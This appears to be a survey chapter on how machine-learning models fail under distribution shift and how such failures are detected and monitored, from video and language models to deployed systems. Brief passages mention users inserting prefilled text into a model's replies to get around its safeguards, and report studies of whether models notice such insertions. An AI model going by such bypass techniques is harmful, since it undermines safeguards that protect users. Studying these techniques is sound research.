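### Storms stronger than those in training

Experimenters can also remove extreme cases from a model's training data. In 2025, Y. Qiang Sun and colleagues trained an AI weather model without the strongest tropical cyclones, and it forecast such storms poorly. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026) cites their work as a reason for concern that AI weather models depend on conditions well represented in their training data.

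The 2026 paper tests three recent models on 178 tropical cyclones and finds that those in operational use improve cyclone forecasts in several respects. Their advantage over a conventional ensemble forecast was larger near cyclones than globally. These results don't contradict Sun's, because these models' training data still included strong cyclones.

The newer models also produce a range of possible outcomes. A wider range could be a sign that a storm is unlike those in the training data. To check this, researchers would have to test a model on storms stronger than any it was trained on.

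### Loud and silent failure

A failure is loud if the model gives wrong answers with low confidence, and silent if it gives them confidently and fluently. The classifier that labels a cow on sand "camel" with a probability of 66% fails loudly, and a 90% threshold catches the error. Suppose it trains longer on the same photographs, memorizes the exceptions, and now treats sand as favoring "camel" by 999 to 1 instead of 19 to 1. Its loss on those photographs improves, but with the same evidence from the cow's shape, the probability of "camel" rises to 99%, so the error passes the threshold and the failure becomes silent.

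Most of these experiments can't show whether the failure was silent, because the researchers did not record the model's confidence when the correlation broke. The model may have given a low probability even to a fluent answer such as "France", which looks like a silent failure. Only the CoinRun study by Trinh and colleagues used confidence to detect failure, and it found that the failure became detectable too late.

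Some errors are easy to catch, even when the model is confident, because they break a known rule. Anyone with a street map can reject an illegal turn, and a physicist can compare a predicted force with Newton's law. Labeling a photograph of a waterbird "landbird" breaks no such rule, so someone has to look at the photograph to catch the error.

Detecting a failure late is also more useful in some tasks than in others. If staff at a photo archive discover that their classifier fails on certain backgrounds, they can relabel the pictures. But by the time the CoinRun agent reaches the right-hand wall, it has already run past the coin, and an agent that had damaged something on the way might be unable to undo it.

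## Experiments that show trained models impossible or senseless events

Some researchers measure how a trained model responds to a failed expectation, as well as its accuracy. They show the model an impossible event or a senseless sentence and compare its response with the one it gives to a matched ordinary case.

This design, the violation-of-expectation test, comes from research on infants, who can't answer questions about what they expect. In a 1985 experiment, Renée Baillargeon, Elizabeth Spelke and Stanley Wasserman showed five-month-olds a screen that swung backward toward a hidden box. The infants looked longer when the screen seemed to pass through the box than when it stopped against it. Infants may also look longer at whatever is brighter or moves more, so experimenters keep the two scenes as alike as they can. They often first show ordinary scenes until the infants lose interest.

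### Prediction error in place of looking time

Researchers use a video model's prediction error because it has no gaze to measure. *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos* (Garrido, Ballas and colleagues, 2025) applies this method to V-JEPA, a Meta model trained on ordinary videos without labels. V-JEPA's encoder turns video frames into features, and its predictor fills in the features of missing frames. In the test, the predictor receives the features of the first frames and predicts those of the next ones. The error is the distance between these predictions and the features the encoder produces from the actual next frames.

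Each pair of videos contains a possible event and an impossible one, such as a ball that rolls behind a screen and never reappears. A model gets a pair right if its prediction error is higher for the impossible video, so guessing gives 50%. V-JEPA got 98% of pairs right on IntPhys, a collection of simple computer-generated scenes, 66% on GRASP and 62% on InfLevel-lab. A model that predicts pixels instead of features did only slightly better than untrained networks, as did two multimodal language models of the time.

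Success depended on the kind of violation. A smaller V-JEPA scored 86% on vanishing objects in IntPhys and 98% on unsupported objects in GRASP, but on GRASP's tests of color, solidity and collision it did not significantly beat untrained networks. Untrained networks scored 58% on the unsupported objects, so some of those pairs can probably be told apart without knowledge of physics. Garrido and colleagues also chose the number of context frames that gave the best result for each model and property.

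A model that scores well on matched pairs may still be unable to reliably flag impossible videos with a single error threshold. Suppose the possible and impossible videos have errors of 0.30 and 0.31 in one scene, and 0.50 and 0.51 in another. The model gets both pairs right because the impossible video has the higher error in each, but any threshold low enough to flag the impossible video in the first scene also flags both videos in the second.

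*IntPhys 2* (Bordes, Garrido and colleagues, 2025) is a harder test, with realistic lighting, moving cameras and objects that pass out of view. Each scene has four videos. In one scene, a silver ball rolls down a path that is either clear or blocked by a brick, and it either continues straight or changes course. The ball should go straight when the path is clear and change course when the brick blocks it, so the other two videos are impossible. A model whose error depended only on the ball's motion would be right for one path and wrong for the other, and so score 50%.

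| Accuracy | IntPhys | IntPhys 2, main set | IntPhys 2, held-out set |
|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | 98.3% | 53.8% | 54.7% |
| V-JEPA 2 | 87.2% | 57.5% | 56.4% |
| Cosmos-4B | 85.4% | 49.4% | 48.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 56.4% | 55.6% | 56.1% |
| People | – | 96.4% | 92.4% |

The original IntPhys had a similar four-video design, so the design alone doesn't explain the drop. The new scenes are more varied, and objects often stay hidden for longer. The main-set scores are also on the high side, since Bordes and colleagues ran most of the models about a dozen times with different settings and reported the best run.

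Su, LeGris and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data*, tested whether video from a child's viewpoint would help. They trained a V-JEPA model on 472 hours of video from cameras worn by three young children. It scored 50% on IntPhys 2. V-JEPA 2, trained on over 1.7 million hours of video, scored 52% in their test. They also plotted the error frame by frame for two pairs of videos, and it rose and fell in much the same way in the possible and impossible versions. In pairs like these, small fluctuations can decide which video has the higher average error.

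### A sphere that stops or falls

Hristov, Slavov and Vasilev (2026), in *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims*, designed an experiment to separate how an object moves from whether that motion is physically possible. A computer-generated sphere falls toward either a solid platform or an opening, then either stops at the platform's height or keeps falling. The possible outcomes are stopping on the platform and falling through the opening. The sphere cannot stop over the opening, where nothing holds it up, or fall through the platform.

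Each of these four cases has 256 versions in three color treatments, for a total of 3,072 clips. V-JEPA2-G, a large version of V-JEPA 2, received the first 12 of each clip's 48 frames and predicted the features of the other 36. For a given scene and color treatment, both endings follow the same 12 frames, so the model makes the same prediction for both, and any difference in error comes from the ending.

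The average error was higher when the sphere stopped, whether or not there was a platform to stop it. The impossible ending therefore had the higher error over the opening, but the lawful ending had the higher error over the platform. Researchers who tested only openings might have concluded that the model expects unsupported objects to fall. A predictor that only extended the sphere's downward motion would also have higher error whenever the sphere stopped, though the experiment doesn't establish that V-JEPA2-G works this way.

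Hristov and colleagues then chose one error threshold on 24 separate scenes and applied it to the rest. Its balanced accuracy, the average of the share of impossible clips it flagged and the share of lawful clips it accepted, was 53.9%. This average combines 80.7% over openings with 27.1% over platforms. The threshold flagged about 69% of lawful clips, including every lawful stop on a platform. Together, these figures imply roughly the following rates:

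| Share of clips flagged | Solid platform | Opening |
|---|---|---|
| Sphere stops | 100% (lawful) | 99% (impossible) |
| Sphere falls | 54% (impossible) | 38% (lawful) |

Used as an alarm, this threshold would detect stopping spheres fairly well but violations of physics poorly.

Prediction error also responded to appearance. In another test, with a smaller V-JEPA 2 model, replacing a clip with copies of a single frame usually raised the error, although nothing moved. Shifting the colors of the whole clip lowered it. The encoder in that test processed each clip as a whole, so later frames could influence the prediction. Three other video models, which predict the result of an action, had higher errors when given the wrong action, as expected, but also when an object's color changed. In one comparison using DINO-WM, the color change added 0.050 to the error, while the wrong action added only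 0.003.

A model's features may contain information that its prediction error does not reveal. Researchers look for it with a probe, a simple classifier trained to read a property from the features. A linear probe on V-JEPA2-G's features distinguished possible from impossible videos in IntPhys 2 with 57.9% accuracy, compared with 49.2% for features from a pixel-predicting model. A similar probe identified which of four color and brightness treatments a video had received with 97.7% accuracy. On videos with their original colors, accuracy at distinguishing possible from impossible videos fell to 54.8%, which was no longer clearly better than using simple pixel statistics.

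The features therefore seem to contain some information about what is possible, though a linear probe can extract little of it. The probe and the falling-sphere test used different videos, so the results don't show that the model had the relevant information about the sphere and failed to use it.

### Sentences that make no sense

When people read a word that makes no sense in its sentence, their brains produce an electrical response called the N400 about 400 milliseconds later. Zacharopoulos and Kyriakoglou (2025), in *In Machina N400*, looked for a counterpart in phi-2, a language model with 2.7 billion parameters and 32 layers. They used 1,520 sentences, half ending in a sensible word and half in a senseless one. In one pair, a baker bakes bread or sunlight.

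A probe was trained to tell whether a sentence made sense from a single number, the average of all of a layer's activations (the numbers the layer computes). It reliably beat chance only in layers 18 to 30 and did best at layer 22, with an AUROC of 0.723.

Zacharopoulos and Kyriakoglou compare this late signal to theories of human reading in which people work out grammar before meaning. The late start may instead come from the probe. A single average discards nearly all of a layer's information, so earlier layers could represent the violation in a pattern that averages out. They also acknowledge that they tested only one model, that the violation always came last, and that words shared by the probe's training and test sentences may have helped it.

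The surprisal of the word itself is a more direct measure and requires no probe. But as with the coin tosses, a high surprisal need not mean that anything is wrong. After "Her surname is", a model divides its probability among thousands of names. A correct name with probability 1/4,096 has a surprisal of 12 bits, while a common grammatical mistake with probability 1/64 has a surprisal of only 6 bits.

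In *Large Language Model probabilities cannot reliably distinguish between possible and impossible language*, Leivada, Montero and colleagues (2025) tested eight models on 50 sentences, each with four alternative endings. In one sentence, John craves a glass of cold water. The alternatives to "cold water" were "cold beer" (less frequent), "water cold" (ungrammatical), "cold tears" (odd but possible) and "cold laptops" (senseless). In all eight models, the ungrammatical, odd and senseless endings raised surprisal significantly more than the less frequent ending did.

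Surprisal did not show what was wrong with an ending. In seven models, ungrammatical and merely odd endings did not differ significantly, and in the eighth the odd ones had higher surprisal. Senseless endings had the highest surprisal in every model. Less frequent words did not significantly raise surprisal in this test, perhaps because beer suits a glass about as well as water does. A rare word that fits its context may therefore raise surprisal less than an odd but grammatical one.

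Surprisal can also be too low when a sentence is wrong. In *When Context Misleads*, Takmaz, Kumar and colleagues (2026) gave ten language models short Dutch stories. In one, Megan eats a pear but does not eat an apple, and the next morning she "again" eats an apple. The word "again" is wrong because she has not eaten an apple earlier in the story. The surprisal of "apple" was higher than in a coherent version, but lower than in an incoherent version that mentioned only pears. Human readers show a similar effect, called a coherence illusion, in which they read the incoherent word faster if a matching word came earlier.

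The apple story resembles the photograph of a cow on sand. Megan, the apple and the act of eating all appear earlier in the story, and only their combination is wrong. A model that gives "apple" a higher probability just because the word appeared before can miss part of the violation.

A probe using features from a Dutch version of GPT-2 could still identify which of four versions of a story the model had read, with 72% accuracy compared with 25% for guessing. The 72% figure is probably too high, because Takmaz and colleagues reported the best result on the test stories from 40 rounds of training. The versions also differ in which earlier nouns match the last one, so the probe may have detected matching words rather than incoherence.

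Hardy and Padó (2026), in *Do Language Models Encode Knowledge of Linguistic Constraint Violations?*, searched for features that specifically represent grammatical mistakes. They used pairs of sentences that differ in one word, such as "the dogs bark" and "the dogs barks", covering 13 kinds of grammatical rule. They separated the activations of six language models into many features, only a few of which are active at a time, and selected those most active on ungrammatical sentences. They then set these features to zero. If the features specifically represented mistakes, this should have raised the probability of ungrammatical sentences without changing that of grammatical ones.

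Removing the features usually made ungrammatical sentences more probable, but it usually affected grammatical ones too. For subject-verb agreement in GPT-2, removing them raised the log-probability of ungrammatical sentences by 0.26 and of grammatical ones by 0.23. Only one kind of rule, in one model, passed all the tests with statistical significance. The models still gave the grammatical sentence a higher probability in 74% to 80% of pairs, so they had some information about the rules. This information may be spread across features that affect the probability of any sentence, or the method may have failed to isolate the right features.

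### Asking a model whether it meant what it wrote

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested whether a language model's answers to questions about its own output depend on its internal state. In one experiment, a Claude model read a sentence and had to say what word came to mind, but Lindsey replaced its answer with a random word such as "bread". When Lindsey asked whether it had meant to say that word, the model typically said it was an accident.

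The model could have given this answer just by rereading the conversation and finding that "bread" did not fit. To check, Lindsey added a pattern representing "bread" to the model's activations while it processed the original sentence. The model then answered more often that it had meant to say "bread", and sometimes invented a reason. The effect depended on the pattern matching the inserted word, and it did not occur when the pattern was added after that word. The answer therefore depended partly on a comparison between the inserted word and what the model had computed beforehand.

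Across 50 pairs of sentences and inserted words, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 showed the largest effect. This is closer to what Davidson required than prediction error or surprisal, because the model reports a mismatch with its own earlier state. The result does not show whether the model has a concept of belief, and Lindsey warns that the mechanism may be shallow and specialized. Users often insert text into a model's answers to get around its safeguards, so training to resist this may have encouraged the model to compare inserted text with its earlier state.

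Lindsey also told models that a researcher might inject a "thought" into their activations, and asked whether they detected one. At the best layer and injection strength, Opus 4.1 detected and correctly named the concept in about 20% of trials. The standard Claude models gave no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection. When Lindsey did not explain the experiment and asked Opus 4.1 only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, 2 of 50 answers suggested that it had detected the injection.

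Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the injected-thought test on two large open models with 821 concepts. At the best layer, Qwen3-235B reported an injection in 54% of its coherent answers and Llama 3.1 405B in 32%. Qwen gave no false alarms in 30 trials, and Llama gave none in 50. But neither model named the right concept more than 14% of the time at any layer, and 75% of Qwen's wrong guesses were "apple". They conclude that the models can detect that something is unusual without detecting what it is.

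Some of these reports may come from a tendency to answer "yes" to strange questions after an injection. At one of the settings where the test worked well, Qwen also said 29% of the time that it felt as though it had hands. It reported injected thoughts more often than that, so this tendency doesn't explain the whole effect.

In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) ran a test closer to the one with "bread". They first found questions on which a model had a stable preference, such as whether it preferred independent or blockbuster games. They then inserted text arguing for the other choice into the model's side of the conversation and asked the model whether it had written all of its earlier text. Claude Opus 4.5 detected 9% to 35% of these insertions, depending on the insertion method, and never misidentified its own text as inserted. With stronger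 prompting, it detected 95% of insertions into its reasoning.

The experimenters also recorded whether the model abandoned the inserted argument and returned to its usual preference. In 32% to 40% of trials, it detected the insertion or returned to its preference, but not both. When they inserted the start of an answer, Opus 4.5 identified the text as foreign but still followed it in 28% of trials. When they invented a complete earlier answer, this happened in only 4% of trials, but in another 28% the model returned to its usual preference while accepting the inserted text as its own.

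The reports were less reliable in realistic transcripts. In a set of coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 denied writing nearly all the text, including most of its own successful work. Opus 4.5 sometimes cited hidden formatting tags that the testing software had added. When Wang and colleagues removed the tags, the answers changed substantially, so some apparent self-recognition came from accidental clues.

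### Signals that a model may not use

The video and sentence tests show only that the models carry a signal of the impossible or senseless event. Researchers compute prediction error and surprisal from a frozen model, and nothing in these tests makes the model act on them. In Wang and colleagues' test, the model does change by returning to a usual preference, but only within the conversation. The answers about "bread" and injected thoughts are the models' own reports.

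A successful probe does not prove that the model uses the information the probe finds. A classifier's final layer, for example, discards much of the information in the classifier's features. Researchers also train the probe with labels marking which events are impossible, which gives it an advantage over the model.

To find out whether a model uses a signal, researchers have to change the signal and measure the effect on the output. When Lindsey added "bread" to the activations, the model's answer changed. Hardy and Padó's intervention also changed the output, but not specifically for mistakes. Takmaz and colleagues switched off 25 of GPT-2's attention heads, the components that retrieve information from earlier words. This changed the surprisal of "apple" when an apple had appeared earlier, but not when the story had mentioned only pears. The heads therefore contribute to the illusion, but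 the experiment did not test whether the model uses the information that the probe read. The probe results for phi-2 and V-JEPA2-G did not include any such intervention.

Whether a signal reaches the output can also depend on the prompt. Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues injected a concept into a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model while it processed the first part of a conversation, then removed the injection and asked the model about it (*Latent Introspection*, 2026). By default, the model answered "yes" with a probability of 0.3% after an injection and 0.2% without one, so a test of its answers alone would have found almost nothing. But when the researchers translated the model's intermediate activations into words, "yes" was much more likely after an injection, with a probability close to 100% around layer 60 of 64. The last two or three layers weakened the signal.

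Adding a document that explained how a model might detect an injection raised the probability of "yes" to 39.9% after an injection, but to only 0.8% without one. But in Llama-3.3-70B, the same document lowered accuracy from 75% to 38%, which is worse than guessing.

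## Monitoring and failure in deployed prediction systems

A signal inside a frozen model is useful only if a person or program checks it. An organization that runs a prediction system can attach a monitor, a separate program that compares recent cases with earlier ones and raises an alarm when they differ by more than chance would explain. A monitor pools cases, so it can detect changes that no single input reveals, such as a rise in dusk photographs from 5% to 40%. Detection is delayed because the monitor has to wait for enough cases.

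### Comparing two batches

A two-sample test checks whether two batches of data could plausibly come from the same distribution. Suppose a classifier answered "camel" for 50 of 100 reference photographs and for 70 of 100 new ones. A chi-squared test gives a p-value of 0.004, which is the chance of a gap at least this large if nothing has changed. If the counts were 5 of 10 and 7 of 10, the proportions would be the same as before, but the p-value would be 0.36, far too high to trigger an alarm.

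Images contain too many numbers for a simple test, so *Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018) compared ways to condense them first. The best method overall uses the classifier's class probabilities. It tests each class separately with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. Testing ten classes gives ten chances of a false alarm, so the method requires a p-value below 0.005 instead of 0.05.

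Across many simulated shifts in small images, this method detected 19% of shifts from 10 images, 47% from 100 and 79% from 10,000. It caught 54% of the large shifts with only 20 images, but needed 10,000 to catch the same share of small ones.

The test also detected a shift in the standard split of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits that researchers had long treated as having no shift. The sixes in the training set lean slightly further to the right than those in the test set. This difference is real but doesn't harm the classifier's performance. To separate harmful shifts from harmless ones, Rabanser and colleagues train a second classifier to distinguish old images from new. People then label the images that it most confidently identifies as new, and the original classifier's accuracy on those images suggests whether the shift is harmful. This method still requires some labels, but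 far fewer than checking the whole batch.

### Tracking the error rate

If correct answers arrive soon after each prediction, a monitor can track the model's errors and detect concept shift, which a monitor that uses only inputs cannot.

*Learning with Drift Detection*, by Gama, Medas and colleagues, presents the Drift Detection Method (DDM). DDM tracks a model's running error rate p and its standard deviation, s = √(p(1 − p)/n), where n is the number of cases so far. It stores the values of p and s from the point where p + s was lowest. DDM issues a warning when the current p + s reaches the stored p plus twice the stored s, and declares a drift when it reaches the stored p plus three times the stored s.

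Suppose the rule "sand means camel" has been wrong on 5% of 1,000 photographs, so s is 0.0069. The warning level is 0.064 and the drift level is 0.071. If the camera moves to the desert farm, where every answer is wrong, DDM warns at the 7th error and declares a drift at the 14th. If the camera had already taken 100,000 photographs, the many earlier correct answers would dilute the new errors, and DDM would not declare a drift until the 145th error.

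After an alarm, DDM also trains a new model on the cases since the warning. Gama and colleagues tried this on electricity prices in New South Wales, where the market had expanded during the period. A decision tree trained on all the past data mispredicted 18.7% of the price changes on the last day, while one trained only on the cases that DDM kept mispredicted 10.4%.

*Learning from time-changing data with adaptive windowing* (Bifet and Gavaldà, 2007) introduced ADWIN, a method that addresses the problem of long records. ADWIN keeps a window of recent results and drops the older part when its average differs from that of the newer part by more than chance would explain. The window therefore grows while the results are stable and shrinks after they change.

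ADWIN and DDM are still standard points of comparison, but both can do badly. In the synthetic data streams of *What Changed?* (2026), ADWIN missed 60% of the drifts in one kind of stream, and DDM raised false alarms on unchanging data at every setting tried. The error-tracking detectors that could be calibrated against false alarms still fired, after calibration, on a stream in which only the inputs had changed, which would have led an engineer to retrain a model unnecessarily. A detector that used only inputs missed every concept shift.

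Scores for drift detectors can be misleading. *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (2026) points out that a common measure of delay leaves out the drifts a detector missed. A detector that caught one of ten drifts immediately and missed the other nine would have a perfect delay score. *The Window Dilemma* (2026) argues more fundamentally that drift detection is an ill-posed problem. One reason may be that the result depends on the length of the periods compared. A monitor that compares each hour of the farm's photographs with the previous hour will find a drift every evening, while one that compares whole weeks will find none, and the photographs alone don't determine which is right.

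### Estimating accuracy without answers

Often the correct answers don't arrive in time, or at all. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, estimate accuracy from the model's confidence instead. Their method, average thresholded confidence (ATC), has two steps:

1. On labeled data from the original distribution, find the threshold at which the share of cases below it equals the model's error rate.
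2. On new data without labels, take the share of cases below the same threshold as the estimated error rate.

If all the shapes are equally clear, the classifier that uses both the animal's shape and the background is right about the 95% of animals on their usual ground, with 99.5% confidence, and wrong about the other 5%, with 66% confidence. Any threshold between those two confidences puts exactly 5% of cases below it. On the desert farm, every photograph falls below the threshold, so ATC correctly estimates an accuracy of zero. This works even if the confidences are inaccurate as probabilities, as long as they are lower where the model is wrong.

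The classifier that uses only the background has 95% confidence on every photograph, so Average Thresholded Confidence (ATC) cannot detect that the classifier's accuracy has fallen to zero.

In tests on image and text data, ATC's estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods. Garg and colleagues also prove that no method can work for every kind of shift. Even with perfect knowledge of the original distribution and the new distribution of inputs, no one can work out an arbitrary classifier's accuracy without assuming enough about the shift to determine the new labels. A method that gives correct estimates when the inputs have shifted can give wrong estimates when the class frequencies have shifted, even if the unlabeled data look identical in both cases.

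A few labeled cases relax this limit. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) combines a small number of them with many unlabeled ones. Its experiments use one labeled case and 15 unlabeled cases at each step. The general idea is to let a model guess the labels and then correct for its mistakes. Suppose the guessed labels give an estimated error rate for the deployed system of 8% on 1,500 unlabeled cases. On 100 labeled cases, they give an estimate of 7%, but the true rate is 12%. Since that estimate is 5 points too low, the corrected estimate is 8% plus 5 points, or 13%.

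### Betting that something has changed

A monitor that runs an ordinary test at the 5% level every day has a 99.4% chance of raising at least one false alarm over 100 days, if the tests are independent. *Retrain or not retrain* (Vovk, Petej and colleagues, 2021) avoids this problem by treating monitoring as a gamble. A tester starts with a capital of 1 and repeatedly bets that the data have changed. The bets are fair if the data have not changed, so a large capital is evidence of a change.

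The bets are on conformal p-values. The monitor gives each case a strangeness score, such as the size of the prediction error. In the version used here, the p-value is the share of all cases, including the new one, that are stranger than the new one, with ties broken at random. If 9 of 99 earlier cases are stranger, the p-value lies between 0.09 and 0.10. Every value between 0 and 1 is equally likely as long as the data come from one distribution, but small values become more common if new cases become stranger.

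Suppose a bet multiplies the capital by 2(1 − p). The average of this factor over all values of p is exactly 1, so the bet is fair. A p-value of 0.1 multiplies the capital by 1.8, and a p-value of 0.9 multiplies it by 0.2. Six values of 0.1 in a row produce

1.8, 3.24, 5.83, 10.5, 18.9, 34.0

and the capital passes 20 at the sixth. A result called Ville's inequality says that, if nothing has changed, the chance of the capital ever reaching c is at most 1/c. An alarm at 20 therefore has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever being false, however long the monitor runs. If more than one tester in 20 could reach 20 and stop there, testers would on average end with more than the 1 they started with, which fair bets don't allow. The process is called a conformal test martingale, a martingale being a fair game in this sense.

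Vovk and colleagues use gentler bets, which multiply the capital by at most 1.4 when p is 0.1. They split the capital between betting on small values of p, betting on large values and not betting. With the 1.4 bet alone, the capital would pass 20 only after nine values of 0.1.

The guarantee slows detection, because the tester usually loses money before anything changes. With the 2(1 − p) bet, the capital typically shrinks by about a quarter per case. After 20 ordinary cases it is about 0.002, and it then takes 16 values of 0.1 to raise it above 20. Older procedures such as CUSUM fix this by measuring growth from the capital's lowest point so far, but their guarantee is weaker. With a threshold of c, the average wait for a false alarm is at least c cases, so false alarms will eventually occur and the threshold has to be much higher to keep them rare.

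In one test, Vovk and colleagues trained models to predict the quality of white wines, then switched to red ones. With a small neural network and an alarm threshold of 100, the alarm came after a median of 55 red wines. With a support vector model, it came after 156. A martingale based only on how much each wine's chemistry differed from that of the training wines raised the alarm after 29. It was the fastest monitor, but it would also have raised the alarm if the model had predicted the quality of red wines well.

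*WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) describes a monitoring system designed to raise an alarm only for changes that matter. The system runs two martingales. One uses only the inputs, and when it grows large enough, the system estimates how the mix of inputs has changed and reweights the earlier cases to match. The main martingale, which also uses the correct answers, then tests new cases against the reweighted ones. If a hospital's patients are now younger but the link between age and sepsis is the same, the reweighting should account for the change and prevent an alarm. If a new microbe makes sepsis more common in children, reweighting can't account for the change, so the main martingale grows.

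An alarm from the main martingale alone suggests concept shift, while growth in both martingales suggests that the inputs are too unusual for reweighting to handle. This diagnosis can be wrong if the inputs and the answers change together, as they did at many hospitals in 2020.

On three datasets with simulated concept shifts, WATCH raised its alarm after an average of 116 to 190 cases, compared with 537 to 803 for an earlier method that has a similar guarantee but tracks a measure of error directly. Ordinary conformal martingales were just as fast, so reweighting reduces needless alarms but doesn't speed up detection. The first four versions of the paper left an assumption out of the main theorem, but the corrected theorem still covers the test that Prinster and colleagues run.

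### COVID-19 in chest X-rays

The arrival of COVID-19 gave researchers a large data shift with a known date. In *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024) used 239,235 chest X-rays taken by a hospital group in Mississauga, Canada, between 2016 and 2020. They fine-tuned a classifier to recognize 14 findings, such as pneumonia, then tested how different monitors would have responded to the images.

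The X-ray classifier's AUROC hardly changed during the first wave of the pandemic. A monitor that combined image features with the classifier's outputs raised an alarm, but after a delay. Each comparison used 500 images from one period of about 30 days and 500 from an earlier one, with a 30-day gap between them. Early in the pandemic, so few people came for X-rays that the researchers sometimes had to extend the period to find 500 images.

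The AUROC measured how well the classifier ranked images for the 14 findings. COVID-19 was not one of them, so a stable AUROC does not show that the classifier worked well on COVID-19 cases. The labels were also extracted by software from radiologists' reports, which may themselves have changed during the pandemic. Patients with other conditions stayed away at the same time, so the mix of images would have changed even if COVID-19 had left no trace on an X-ray. The alarm therefore does not show that the monitor detected the disease.

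Kore and colleagues then artificially changed the mix of patients. Their monitor detected a 5% increase in patients aged 18 to 35, but needed a 30% increase to detect a change in patients over 65. With batches of 4,000 X-rays, which a small hospital might need months to take, it detected a 40% increase in men. With batches of 500, it detected none of the increases in men that they tried.

One argument for monitoring inputs as well as accuracy is that a hospital may measure accuracy on the wrong sample. Suppose a model is wrong about 8% of men and 20% of women, and staff check 90 men and 10 women each month because that was once the mix of patients. They find an error rate of about 9%. If the mix reverses to 90% women, the true rate rises to about 19%, but staff still find about 9% in their monthly sample.

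### When a detected change does no harm

A correct alarm about a model's inputs or features doesn't necessarily mean that the model is making more errors. Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this in *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?* with two chest X-ray classifiers. Each classifier turns an image into 1,024 features, and changing those features along 1,013 independent directions has no effect on the final layer's output. They moved the features only along these directions, so every output stayed the same. A monitor on the features raised an alarm in all six tests, while a monitor on the logits did not raise an alarm in any of them.

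They also altered the images in 30 ways, for example by blurring or darkening them. The feature monitor raised an alarm in 97% of these tests and the logit monitor in 52%. They measured harm with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the true label (1 or 0). The change in the average predicted probability best predicted how much the Brier score would worsen. Its average error was 0.0068, compared with 0.0148 for assuming the average harm seen in other tests. The feature signals did no better than that assumption.

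The result depends on how harm is defined. When Badea and colleagues measured harm as loss of AUROC instead, one of the feature signals was the best indicator. Both classifiers fell short of the study's minimum AUROC of 0.75, scoring 0.733 and 0.714. The researchers disclosed the shortfall but kept the classifiers, then repeated the experiment with two better networks. The features again shifted without affecting the outputs, and the feature monitor again detected the shift.

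In other fields too, changes in a model's inputs can be a poor guide to changes in its errors. In *Label-Free Performance Monitoring of Wireless Foundation Models* (2026), a monitor of the inputs to a radio-network model flagged 43% of one set of time windows in which the model's errors had not grown, but only 13% of another set in which they had grown severely. An engineer who investigated the alarms in order would have spent most of the time on shifts that had not increased the errors. *Detecting Performance Degradation under Data Shift in Pathology Vision-Language Model* (2026) also found that a fall in the model's confidence was a more direct sign of lower performance than a change in the images, though this sign helps only with shifts that make the model less confident.

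Accounts of monitors detecting problems in routine use are rarer than experiments. One comes from Clalit Health Services in Israel, which uses a model to choose chronically ill patients for follow-up by nurses. In mid-2023, according to *A global log for medical AI* (2025), its monitor detected a shift in the recorded values of one blood test, lactate dehydrogenase. Clalit then reran the model on past data with and without a correction for the shift. The shift seems to have mattered little, but according to the case study, a similar shift in a more important input could have affected the final risk scores.

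### Sepsis alerts

Many US hospitals use record-keeping software from Epic Systems, which also supplies a model that estimates a patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hospitals adopted the model widely before outsiders had tested it. In 2021 Andrew Wong and colleagues published a test on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. The model's AUROC was 0.63. At the threshold they examined, it raised an alert in 18% of stays but identified only a third of the patients with sepsis. About 7% of all stays involved sepsis, so roughly one in eight stays with an alert did.

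Later evidence shows that the model's performance at that hospital was near the average. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* combines three studies totaling 922,754 cases and reports an AUROC of 0.65, below the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported. Performance varied widely between hospitals. According to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, AUROCs in external validations ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83.

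The University of Michigan's hospital switched the model off in April 2020. In a 2021 letter to the *New England Journal of Medicine*, Samuel Finlayson and colleagues blamed spurious alerts that followed changes in the patient population during the pandemic. Before 2020, a fever in a hospital patient was fairly good evidence of a bacterial infection. It became weaker evidence once many patients had fevers from a virus. The inputs had shifted, and so had the correct answers for some of them.

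Wong's data came from 2018 and 2019, so the model was already performing poorly at that hospital before the pandemic, which therefore can't explain the low AUROC. The cause could be differences between hospitals, a different definition of sepsis or weaknesses the model always had. The shutdown is still evidence that a shift made the alerts worse.

The failure came to light because false alerts interrupt doctors and nurses, who complain about them. If the pandemic had instead made the model miss more cases of sepsis, the first sign would have been fewer alerts, which busy staff might have welcomed.

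Epic has since replaced the model. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* covers 227,091 hospital stays in four US health systems and reports AUROCs of 0.82 to 0.92 for the second version. Most of that version's many alerts are still false, so the study recommends that each hospital test the model on its own patients.

### Google Flu Trends

Google Flu Trends is the classic case of a system that kept producing estimates after the correlation behind it stopped holding. From 2008, it used Google searches to estimate how common flu was in the United States. Google chose the search terms from about 50 million candidates because their frequency rose and fell with official figures on doctor visits. With so many candidates, some will match a winter pattern by accident.

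Google Flu Trends missed the first wave of the 2009 swine flu, which came outside the usual season. Google revised the service, which then began to overestimate flu. David Lazer and colleagues reported in *Science* in 2014 that its estimates were too high in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011. In early 2013 it estimated about twice as many flu-related doctor visits as official figures showed. Google stopped publishing the estimates in 2015.

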